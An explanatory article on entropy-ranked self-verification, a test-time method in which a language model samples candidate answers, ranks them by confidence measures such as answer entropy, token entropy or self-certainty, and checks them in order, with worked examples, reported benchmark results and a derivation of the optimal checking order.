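# Entropy-ranked self-verification: having a language model check its own candidate answers in order of confidence

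## What the procedure is and what it is for

Entropy-ranked self-verification uses extra computation on a question after a language model's training has ended. The model answers the same question several times, a program ranks the answers by how confident the model was in each, and the model then checks them in that order until one passes. The answers can differ because the model picks each word partly at random, so another run may follow a different line of reasoning. A *candidate* is one complete sampled answer with its reasoning. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and low entropy means that the model concentrates on few options. *Self-verification* means that the model judges whether its own answer is correct, without outside feedback such as a test run or an answer key.

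The generic loop has seven steps:

1. Sample N candidates for the question.
2. Group the candidates that share a final answer.
3. Give each group a confidence score, for instance one built from entropy.
4. Sort the groups, most confident first.
5. Show the model a candidate from the first group and ask whether its answer is correct.
6. If the model accepts, return that answer and stop. If it rejects, move to the next group.
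7. If the model rejects every group, return a default, such as the most common answer.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving A five times, B three times and C twice. If the confidence score is each answer's share of the samples, the answers are checked in the order A, B, C. If B is correct and the checker makes no mistakes, it rejects A, accepts B and stops without checking C. If none of the three is correct, it rejects them all and the procedure returns its default, A.

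No established algorithm goes by this name, and researchers have mostly studied the parts separately. Doris, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use entropy statistics over a set of parallel samples as a signal of solution quality. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) run the loop without the ranking. A model generates up to ten answers, stopping when a checker accepts one, and the last answer stands if none passes. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) formalizes checking in rank order for a ranked pool from any source. Its central quantity is the first acceptable rank, κ = min{j : candidate j is acceptable}, which is infinite if no candidate is acceptable. In the example κ is 2. Each check in that formal setting reveals the true verdict, but a model checking its own work can get the verdict wrong, which causes most of the difficulty.

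### Why anyone checks

The obvious alternative to checking is a *majority vote*, which returns the most common final answer among the candidates. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to the right answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers. With forty samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Voting doesn't require judging the candidates, so checking has to be more accurate than voting or match its accuracy with less computation.

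There is room for improvement because models often produce right answers that lose the vote. Two quantities measure this. *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt is correct, and *pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N attempts is. If B is right in the example, three of the ten candidates are correct, so the estimate of pass@1 is 0.3, while the full set of ten certainly contains a right answer. For a smaller draw of k candidates from N, of which c are correct, the estimate is

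pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick k things from n. Three draws give 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. The shortcut of putting 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.66, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the shortcut comes out too low on average.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct sample eventually passed 95%, but majority voting levelled off at around 100 samples because a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that, in general, the accuracy of a vote converges to a limit that depends only on the model's own distribution of answers as samples accumulate. If a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of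 50%, 30% and 20%, a vote over a thousand samples will return A almost every time. If B is correct, the vote does worse than a single attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

Weak models on hard material run into this a lot. On the 198 science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one small model family and on 65.7% for another. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, give a case that is easy to picture. Asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*, a model answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, who did write it, 42 times. (One further sample said "steven king", and the count put it in a group of its own, so even the grouping step can go wrong.)

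In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions, taking 16 samples per question from each model. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time, so choosing perfectly among the samples would have added 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32 to 56%). On the central estimate, therefore, checking the existing candidates could not have corrected more than half of the wrong votes.

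A checker also needs correct minority answers to have sound reasoning behind them. If they were right only by luck, their reasoning would look no better than the reasoning behind wrong answers. *Large Language Monkeys* reports a small test of this, based on hand-grading 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers. More than 90% were sound, as were most of those for problems that the model got right at most one time in ten.

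### Choosing, declining and rewriting

People use the verdict of a check for different purposes, and results for one purpose do not carry over to another.

The loop chooses among candidate answers. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, in which the model checks arithmetic by working backwards. The model rewrites a candidate's answer as a known fact, the procedure hides one number from the original problem, and the model tries to recover it. In one problem, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at 13 dollars an hour, and the model has to find her weekend earnings, which are 169 dollars. With 169 written in and the 10 hidden, the model solves (X + 3) × 13 = 169 and recovers 10. A candidate that wrongly included Friday would give 286, and working backwards from it would produce 19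 instead of 10, which would count against that candidate. The method hides each number in turn because some, like Friday's 9 hours, don't affect the answer, so hiding them alone would test nothing. For questions without convenient numbers, the model judges whether all the statements are consistent, answering true or false.

Weng and colleagues drew five candidates per question, ran the backward check ten times on each, and returned the candidate with the highest score. They did not rank the candidates beforehand or stop early. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.81% with a single attempt to 65.14%. Majority voting alone reached 78.00%, and using the backward check to re-rank the vote's top two answers raised this only to 78.32%, so a vote could supply most of the check's gain over a single attempt. On 601 questions where the pool held one right answer and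 at least one wrong one, the check still picked the right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random pick.

*Declining to answer* involves checking only one answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, has a model pick an option on a multiple-choice question and then asks the same model whether that option is correct. The probability it gives to "True" is the answer's score, and a system can withhold low-scoring answers. The system doesn't replace the answers it withholds, so the check helps if errors are concentrated among them. That condition is still hard to meet. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement among samples, the model's stated confidence and the probability of "True" on 50 hard questions per benchmark, and found none of them reliable enough alone to decide when to abstain.

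*Rewriting the answer*, or *self-correction*, means that the model reviews and revises its own answer. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) use it in *LLM-as-an-Improver* because even a perfect chooser fails if all the candidates are wrong. Their method first picks a winner. If the scores look poor, the model repairs the winner, repairs the runner-up and attempts the problem again with a new approach. Another round of checking then decides between the original winner and the new versions. Rewriting can therefore reach an answer that no sample contained, but review can also change a correct answer into a wrong one, which is called a *harmful flip*.

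### Measuring a checker and a confidence score

A checker that says yes or no has two error-related rates. The *true-acceptance rate*, β, is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The *false-acceptance rate*, α, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A checker that accepts everything has a perfect β and is useless, so neither rate means much without the other. Lu and colleagues combine them by asking what share of accepted answers is correct. If single attempts succeed with probability p and the model keeps sampling until the checker accepts, that share is

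pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

If 30% of candidates are correct (p = 0.3) and the model accepts 90% of correct candidates (β = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (α = 0.3), an accepted answer has about a 56% chance of being correct. If β equals α, that chance is exactly p, so checking does not improve accuracy.

We can use the same rates to work out what the ranked loop gains and risks in the example, if the verdicts are independent and the default is A. If B is right, the loop wrongly accepts A with probability 0.3. Otherwise it reaches B and accepts it with probability 0.9, so it returns the right answer 63% of the time, while the vote never would. If A is right, the checker accepts it at once 90% of the time, and in another 5% or so of cases the loop rejects all three answers and falls back on A. In the remaining 5%, it returns a wrong answer where the vote was right. Ma and Zhang distinguish the two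 kinds of change as rescues and regressions. The net change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions.

Confidence scores are graded, so they need other measures. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In the example with B right and sample share as the score, there are 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate. The correct one scores higher only in the six pairs that involve C, so the AUROC is 6/21, or 0.29. With A right it would be 1. The AUROC of a self-check can also be above or below chance. In Phalod's tests on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, asking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about its own answers gave 0.886, against 0.555 for a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words. On TruthfulQA,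 a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small TinyLlama model's self-check gave 0.363, which means its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its correct ones.

*Calibration* is a different property, which *Certainty robustness* (2026) defines as the alignment between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A score can rank answers well but be badly calibrated, or vice versa. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

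Their measurements on nine models follow the same pattern. The best-calibrated method, in which the model rates its answer 0 or 1, gave the right answer the higher score in only 52.2% of within-question pairs. The probability that the model assigns to the "1" was less well calibrated but scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs. It was also the most useful of the four methods for weighting a vote, while the plain 0-or-1 rating was the least useful. An AUROC computed separately for each question, as in *Score × Decoder* (2026), is therefore more informative than a calibration figure about how well a method ranks candidates.

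### Two opposite orders

For each question, the model checks its candidate answers from most to least confident and stops at the first one it accepts. The aim is to reach an acceptable answer in few checks, so it starts with the answer most likely to be right.

Someone looking for errors checks answers *least confident first*, usually across many questions. A reviewer with 200 answered questions and time to check 20 does best to start with those where the model was least sure. The example question, where only five of ten samples agree, would come well before one where all ten do. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) includes a prompt based on this idea, which instructs the model to pause and try another approach when it reports low confidence. Tomihari and Ichikawa's repair step likewise runs only when every candidate scores low or too many judgements remain unresolved.

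Checking the most confident answers first requires a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, but checking the least confident first does not. The 0.95-and-0.05 score can't be used to choose between two candidates, yet it would work very well for sorting questions for review.

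## Entropy as a measure of confidence

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure how uncertain the outcome of a random choice is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the *Shannon entropy* is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where Σ adds up the terms for all the outcomes. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33.

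Researchers apply the formula both to the final answers that a language model gives over repeated attempts at a question and to the *token* (a word or part of a word) that it writes next. Only token entropy can rank the candidates, because it can be calculated for each one, whereas entropy over final answers gives a single value for the whole question.

### Entropy over final answers

*Answer-distribution entropy* uses the share of samples that give each answer:

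H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) = (number of samples with answer a) / N.

In the running example, A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were identical and 1.10 if three answers were equally common, so an estimate of 1.03 means the model's answers are spread almost as evenly as three options allow. Ten samples can miss rare answers, which makes the estimate too low on average. A standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2N) for K distinct answers in N samples, which raises the estimate here to 1.13.

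The entropy is a single number for the whole question. It would still be 1.03 if C had five votes and A had two, because the formula ignores which answer has which share. A program can use it to flag this question as more doubtful than one where nine samples agree and one differs (0.33 nats), but not to decide whether to check A or B first. The separate terms of the sum don't rank the answers by likelihood either, since the largest term is B's and the smallest is C's.

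Ranking the candidates by share gives the order A, B, C, as before, and requires nothing beyond the samples. But this ranking always puts the majority's answer first, while a score computed from each candidate alone could put B first.

Both the entropy and the shares depend on deciding when two answers are the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023 for answers that the model can word in many ways. A program first groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then applies the usual formula to the groups:

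H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the total probability of all the answers in group g. The share of samples that fall in the group can stand in for that probability. "Dean Koontz" and "Dean Koontz wrote it" then count as one answer. Semantic entropy is still one number per question, so it has the same limit as a tool for ordering, though the shares of its groups can order candidates.

### Entropy inside one candidate

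At every position in a solution, the model computes a probability for each token it could write next. The *token entropy* at position t is

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j),

where j runs over the vocabulary. Averaging over the T tokens of a candidate gives its mean token entropy, (H₁ + … + H_T)/T, and a lower average means that the model hesitated less while writing. Since each candidate has its own average, this score can rank candidates within a question. It also requires no extra calls to the model, which computes the probabilities anyway.

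Programs often have access to only the few most likely tokens at each position. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, take the top 20, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the entropy in bits. When they compared lists of 5 and 20 tokens on one model, the longer list raised the measured entropies by more than a fifth but barely changed how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. Entropy values from two systems are therefore comparable only if both use the same number of tokens.

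*Sequence likelihood* is an older relative that looks only at the tokens the model actually wrote. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35 and a 100-token answer one of about 0.00003. The usual remedy is the average log-probability,

(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

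which is −0.105 for both answers. *Perplexity* is the exponential of minus this average, so the two always rank candidates identically. If the model samples directly from its own probabilities, the expected value of −log p at each position is exactly the token entropy there. The likelihood score is thus a noisier reading of the same uncertainty, because it depends on which token the model happened to draw.

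Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure instead how far each token distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, in which all V tokens of the vocabulary have probability 1/V. Their *self-certainty* is the average over positions of

KL(U‖pₜ) = −(1/V) Σ log(V · pₜ(j)).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Self-certainty uses KL(U‖p), where U is the uniform distribution and p is the model's distribution over the next token. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on how thoroughly the model has ruled out the unlikely ones. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz et al., 2026) gives the formula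 for the opposite direction, KL(p‖U) = log V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy of p. Ranking by KL(p‖U) is therefore the same as ranking by low entropy.

Entropy and self-certainty can disagree even with a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position, and 0.9, 0.0998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 at another. The first distribution has lower entropy (0.17 nats against 0.33), so by entropy the model is more confident there. But the second has higher self-certainty (3.82 against 2.08), because it gives two of the four tokens a probability of only 0.0001.

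Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a shortened version of self-certainty. Their token confidence is −(1/k) Σ log pₜ(j) over the k most likely tokens, with k = 20. A higher score means more confidence, because when the top token has nearly all the probability, the other nineteen are very unlikely and their negative log probabilities are large.

Their main change is in how they combine the token scores. Averaging over a long solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence. If 200 tokens out of 10,000 jump from an entropy of 0.3 to 2.0, the average rises by only 0.034. Fu and colleagues therefore average over sliding windows of, for instance, 2,048 tokens, and score a solution by its least confident window or by the mean of its least confident tenth of windows. *Tail confidence* uses only the last 2,048 tokens, because a solution can start well and still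 go wrong near the end.

### Separating right from wrong across questions

Some of the largest reported entropy gaps between right and wrong answers come from comparing answers to different questions. Sharma and Chopra recorded the mean token entropy of one first attempt per question, using three reasoning-oriented models on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They report values of Cohen's d, the difference between the average entropies of right and wrong answers divided by their pooled standard deviation, from 0.66 to 1.95. If both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, those values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.68 and 0.92.

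The highest value came from Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, where correct answers averaged 0.244 bits of entropy and wrong ones 0.447. At the reported accuracy of 70%, that compares 21 correct answers with nine wrong ones. Because the model attempted each question only once, the gap may largely reflect higher entropy on hard questions. It doesn't show that the lower-entropy answer of two to the same question is more likely to be right.

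Entropy also varies with the model and the benchmark. Qwen3-30B's wrong answers on AIME 2024 averaged 0.447 bits, less than the 0.720 bits for correct answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Qwen3-30B's correct answers on GPQA Diamond averaged 0.403 bits, close to the average for its wrong answers on AIME. Sharma and Chopra found no threshold that works across models and benchmarks, so they calibrate one for each pair. Their simplest threshold, the mean entropy of correct answers, needs five to ten examples. Ranking candidates within a question avoids this problem because it only compares candidates from the same model.

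Sharma and Chopra found no usable gap on a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its correct answers on GPQA Diamond averaged 0.242 bits and its wrong ones 0.255, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). They attribute this to the model not having had the reinforcement learning used to train the reasoning models. One model isn't enough evidence to establish that, and Kang and colleagues got useful rankings from a smaller model in the same family using a different score.

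Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, uses answer-distribution entropy to score a single solution. After each reasoning step, the program cuts the solution off, has the model finish it five times and computes the entropy of the five final answers. This gives a sequence of entropies H₀, H₁, …, H_N. Zhao calls the solution *monotone* if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

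In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, monotone solutions, in which entropy never rose, were correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. Accuracy was 50.8% for solutions with exactly one rise in entropy and 28.6% for those with two or more. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06, p = 0.31).

Later runs found a gap in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. It was 11.5 points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 33.3 points on 500 MATH problems, and between 5.2 and 13.8 points when Zhao repeated the pilot with three random seeds. Overall accuracy was 63% in the pilot but about 90% in the full GSM8K run. That difference is far too large to be sampling luck, so something other than the number of problems must have changed. These experiments also used one solution per question, so they don't test ranking several candidates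 for the same question. At the pilot's rate of about 25 short completions per solution, scoring ten candidates would take around 250.

Giannone and colleagues deliberately compare entropy between problems. They average the token entropy near the end of every sample for a problem and use that average to decide which problems get more computation. On the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament, the average had an AUROC above 0.79 for identifying problems that their model rarely solved.

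### Ordering candidates within a question

The direct test of a ranking is how often its top candidate is right. Kang and colleagues ran this test with Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, with 64 samples per question, the candidate with the highest self-certainty was right 56.70% of the time, compared with 49.09% for the first sample that contained an answer, so the score carries information about which candidate is right. Majority voting on the same samples was more accurate, at 63.40%. It was also more accurate on GSM8K, at 90.99% compared with 88.90% for choosing the candidate with the highest self-certainty.

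Combining the score with the vote worked slightly better than voting alone. Kang and colleagues rank all N candidates by self-certainty and give the candidate at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer, an adaptation of the Borda count used in elections. With p = 0 every candidate has one vote, and as p grows the top candidate comes to dominate. Suppose that the ten candidates in the running example rank as B, B, A, C, B, A, A, C, A, A. With p = 1 they carry 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 vote, which gives B 25 votes, A 20 and C 10. The best setting on MATH with 64 samples, p = 1.2, scored 64.10%, or 0.7 points above the plain vote. Kang and colleagues chose p by comparing results across settings, so part of this small gain may come from the choice.

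The loop needs one score for each group of candidates that share an answer, so it matters how their scores are combined. In their comparison, adding up the self-certainty within each group gave 63.51% on MATH, almost the same as the vote. Averaging it gave 32.94%, much worse than a single attempt, though the average did better with 8 samples, at 46.92%. This is probably because the average for an answer that appears once is just one score, and more samples bring more such answers, so one of them often gets the highest average by luck. A program that orders groups by mean confidence would therefore tend to check odd, rare answers first.

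Fu and colleagues tested three models on up to five benchmarks each, for 14 combinations, with 512 samples per question. Weighting each vote by its solution's average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with an unweighted vote. On the HMMT 2025 problems, average confidences ranged from roughly 14 to 22, so the votes had fairly similar weights.

Discarding candidates had more effect. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of solutions with the highest tail confidence and held a weighted vote among them, accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 combinations and fell in three. DeepSeek-8B went from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. This is the best published support here for trusting the most confident candidates, but the vote still includes about 51 of them, so it doesn't show that the single most confident one is reliable.

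A confidence score can also save computation before a candidate is complete. In the online version of the method, the model first writes 16 full solutions. The program then stops any new solution as soon as the confidence of its current window drops below a threshold set from those 16. It also stops sampling once the weighted votes largely agree. With the stricter threshold, DeepSeek-8B used 77.9% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than a 512-sample vote, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

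*Inverse-entropy voting* weights each candidate by 1/H, where H is its mean token entropy. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared it with a plain vote over six independent samples in six combinations of model and benchmark. It scored higher in all six, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. The four largest gains were all on AIME, where one question out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The other two, on GPQA Diamond, amount to one question and three questions out of 198. The consistent direction is mild evidence for the method, but the differences are so small that its average benefit could be close to zero.

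The running example suggests why the gains are small. For B's three votes to outweigh A's five, B's candidates would need less than 60% of the entropy of A's. Correct answers averaged less than 60% of the entropy of wrong ones in only two of the nine combinations for which *Think Just Enough* reports average entropies, both with Qwen3-30B on AIME. Those averages also include differences between easy and hard questions, so the ratios within a question are probably closer to 1.

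Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, look at where in a solution the uncertainty occurs. They argue that high entropy early on can be useful exploration, while high entropy near the end suggests unresolved confusion. A *high-entropy phase* begins at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% for that solution, and it ends after two consecutive low-entropy tokens. If phase n has mₙ tokens and its midpoint is at position pₙ in a solution of L tokens, the *entropy centroid* is

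C = Σ mₙpₙ / (L · Σ mₙ).

If a 1,000-token solution has a 40-token uncertain phase centred on token 120 and a 10-token one centred on token 700, its centroid is (40 × 120 + 10 × 700)/(1,000 × 50), or 0.24. Swapping the positions of the two phases would raise the centroid to 0.58, even though the amount of uncertain text would be the same. The method discards outliers, such as solutions stuck in repetition, and returns the candidate with the lowest centroid. Because the thresholds are percentiles within each solution, the method doesn't need a new entropy cut-off for every model.

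Across five models and six tasks, the lowest-centroid candidate beat the average single attempt in all 30 combinations, by an average of 5.3 points. Choosing the most self-certain candidate gave less consistent results in the same tests. It beat the average attempt on four of six tasks for Qwen3-14B but did worse on five of six for GPT-OSS-120B. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B's most self-certain candidate was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for its average candidate.

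The centroid's advantage mostly disappears when it is compared with majority voting. The table gives the percentage accuracy of majority voting, followed by that of selecting the lowest centroid, both with 64 samples. Minerva Math contains undergraduate-level quantitative problems, and Synlogic contains logic puzzles.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | Synlogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 80.0 / 86.7 | 56.3 / 55.9 | 46.9 / 50.0 |
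| Ministral-3-14B | 40.0 / 40.0 | 55.2 / 50.4 | 41.1 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.6 / 58.1 | 49.1 / 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 / 90.0 | 39.7 / 40.1 | 68.9 / 67.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.0 / 83.3 | 56.3 / 57.0 | 48.0 / 56.0 |

The centroid is higher in seven cases, equal in two and lower in six, and its average lead is about 0.2 points. Adding or removing the outlier filter also changed the AIME results by 3.3 to 6.7 points, as much as any gap in that column. Still, a method that picks a single candidate and does as well as voting is useful for tasks such as writing code, where there is no short answer to vote on.

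Giannone and colleagues report a similar split for tail entropy. They take the median token entropy near the end of each candidate and return the candidate with the lowest value. The size of the window they use depends on the average length and entropy of all the candidates. With Qwen3-4B, this method scored 5.0 to 11.6 points below majority voting on three years of AIME, but 3.3 to 5.3 points above it on two years of HMMT, GPQA Diamond and a coding benchmark.

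No entropy-based score in these experiments reliably orders candidates better than vote share does. Combining the two gives better results, either by weighting votes by confidence or by voting only among the confident candidates. These results favour using vote share as the main ordering in the loop, with a token-based score to break ties or to choose which candidate represents a group.

### Confident errors, length and wording

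All these scores measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong. If all ten samples repeat the same misconception, answer-distribution entropy is 0, which indicates maximum confidence. Token-based scores have the same weakness. When Fu and colleagues kept only the top 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to HMMT 2025 by tail confidence, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. They attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. Keeping the top 90% left accuracy at 92.9%, but such a mild filter rarely changes the result of a vote.

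Confident errors also explain why the total fall in entropy did not predict correctness in Zhao's experiments. Wrong solutions showed a slightly larger average fall than correct ones (0.68 against 0.59 nats) because some of them settled quickly on an answer. Of the 221 monotone solutions in the pilot, 69 (31.2%) were wrong.

Selecting for confidence can also favour the wrong qualities on open-ended tasks. Giannone and colleagues tried tail entropy on HealthBench-Hard, where a grader scores medical responses against a list of expert criteria. The most confident responses scored 1.5% lower than an average single response. They suggest that a confident response may miss some criteria, and a hesitant one may include a caveat that earns points.

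Dividing by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty on long solutions, but it can bias the scores in their favour. Kang and colleagues plotted confidence against length for 64 responses per question on a set of recent mathematics problems. Longer responses tended to score as more confident on every measure they tried except self-certainty. Perplexity was especially misleading because it often favoured responses that never reached an answer. Many of these kept repeating the same text, which is easy to predict, so each repetition improved the average.

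Solution length is related to correctness, so a new score should at least predict correctness better than length does. In Zhao's pilot, trusting shorter solutions first did as well as the monotone test on error rate averaged over every possible cut-off (0.310 against 0.311, where lower is better). The monotone test did better at the one cut-off it was designed for, with 68.8% accuracy against 65.6% when each method answered 73.7% of the questions. Some of the monotone test's effect also remained after statistically controlling for length.

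The answer-based measures change when the same answer is written in different ways. Suppose A is one half, and three of its five samples write "1/2" while two write "0.5". An exact text comparison counts four answers, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.37 nats although the model is no less certain, and A now only ties with B. The problem is extreme when the answers are computer programs, because two correct programs rarely match character for character. On the coding benchmark in Giannone and colleagues' tests, majority voting scored 18.2%, compared with 19.0% for a single attempt.

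Grouping by meaning fixes the "1/2" case, but grouping too strictly separates paraphrases, and grouping too loosely merges different answers and understates the model's uncertainty. If a loose rule put B and C together, their group would have a share of 0.5 and tie with A, and the checker could then accept or reject two different answers based on one candidate. Mean token entropy avoids the grouping problem if each candidate is ranked separately, but it also counts uncertainty about wording. Splitting probability between "so" and "therefore" raises token entropy without making the answer any less certain.

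## Checking the most likely answer first

The case for checking answers in order of confidence rests on four assumptions:

- The confidence score ranks the answers by how likely they are to be right.
- Every check costs the same.
- The checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.
- The search stops at the first acceptance.

If all four conditions hold, this order takes the fewest checks on average. If some checks take more time or compute than others, the rule needs only a small change. An imperfect checker matters more, because the order then affects which answer the program returns as well as how many checks it makes.

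### Why this order takes the fewest checks

Suppose exactly one of the answers is right. If it is in position k, the program finds it on the kth check, so the expected number of checks is

p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …,

where pₖ is the probability that the answer in position k is right.

The proof compares two adjacent answers, one with probability p in position k and one with probability q in position k + 1. Together they add kp + (k + 1)q to the expected number of checks. In the opposite order they add kq + (k + 1)p, which is p − q more, and the other terms stay the same. So whenever a less likely answer comes just before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the expected number of checks. Repeated swaps turn any order into descending order of probability without ever raising that number, so no other order has a lower one.

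If the vote shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the running example are the probabilities that A, B and C are right, checking in the order A, B, C takes 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 checks on average. The reverse order takes 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.3, and a random order takes 2. If one of the three answers were guaranteed to be right, the program could skip the last check, and the averages for the first two orders would drop to 1.5 and 1.8. There is usually no such guarantee, and when none of the answers is right, the program makes all three checks regardless of order.

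Sometimes several candidates are acceptable, such as two different solutions to the same coding problem. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses the same swap for candidates that pass or fail independently. If two candidates have probabilities p and q of passing, the program needs the second check with probability 1 − p when the first candidate is checked first, and 1 − q when the order is swapped. The chance that both fail is the same in either order, so starting with the more likely candidate, the one with probability p, saves p − q checks on average.

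The argument depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a badly calibrated score works as well as a calibrated one if it ranks the answers the same way. But the ranking must still be right on average. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested scores that were at best modestly better than chance at ranking answers to the same question, so the real saving is probably smaller than in the example.

Longer solutions take more compute to check because the model has more to read. Suppose answer i has probability pᵢ of being right and takes cᵢ units of compute to check. Checking i just before j avoids the check of j whenever i is right, which saves pᵢcⱼ units on average. The opposite order saves pⱼcᵢ. The program should therefore check answers in descending order of pᵢ/cᵢ, the probability of success per unit of compute. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and checking A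 takes 3 units while checking B or C takes 1, the best order is B, C, A. It takes 3.2 units on average, compared with 3.7 for A, B, C.

Tomihari and Ichikawa also divide by cost, but their method looks for the best candidate within a budget instead of stopping at the first one that passes. It splits the judgement of each candidate into separate items and judges every item once. It then spends the remaining budget on items that could still change the selection, giving priority to those whose verdicts have high entropy.

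### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the checker has a true-acceptance rate of β and a false-acceptance rate of α, and that its verdicts are independent. To return a right answer in position k, the program needs the checker to reject the k − 1 wrong answers ahead of it and then accept it. The probability of returning the right answer is therefore

β[p₁ + (1 − α)p₂ + (1 − α)²p₃ + …].

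The weights shrink with each position, so descending order now also gives the highest accuracy. The table shows the running example with β = 0.9. A result counts as wrong if the checker rejects all three answers.

| α | Accuracy, most likely first | Accuracy, least likely first | Checks, most likely first | Checks, least likely first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| 0.3 | 72.7% | 59.0% | 1.55 | 1.86 |
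| 0.8 | 51.1% | 25.2% | 1.17 | 1.21 |

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the order affects only the number of checks. At α = 0.3, the order changes accuracy by almost 14 points. At α = 0.8, checking in descending order is barely more accurate than returning A unchecked, which is right 50% of the time. Checking in ascending order is only half as accurate as returning A unchecked. The number of checks falls as α rises, but only because wrong acceptances end the search early. Returning A when the checker rejects everything raises the accuracy of both orders by 2.5 points at α = 0.3 and 0.2 points at α = 0.8.

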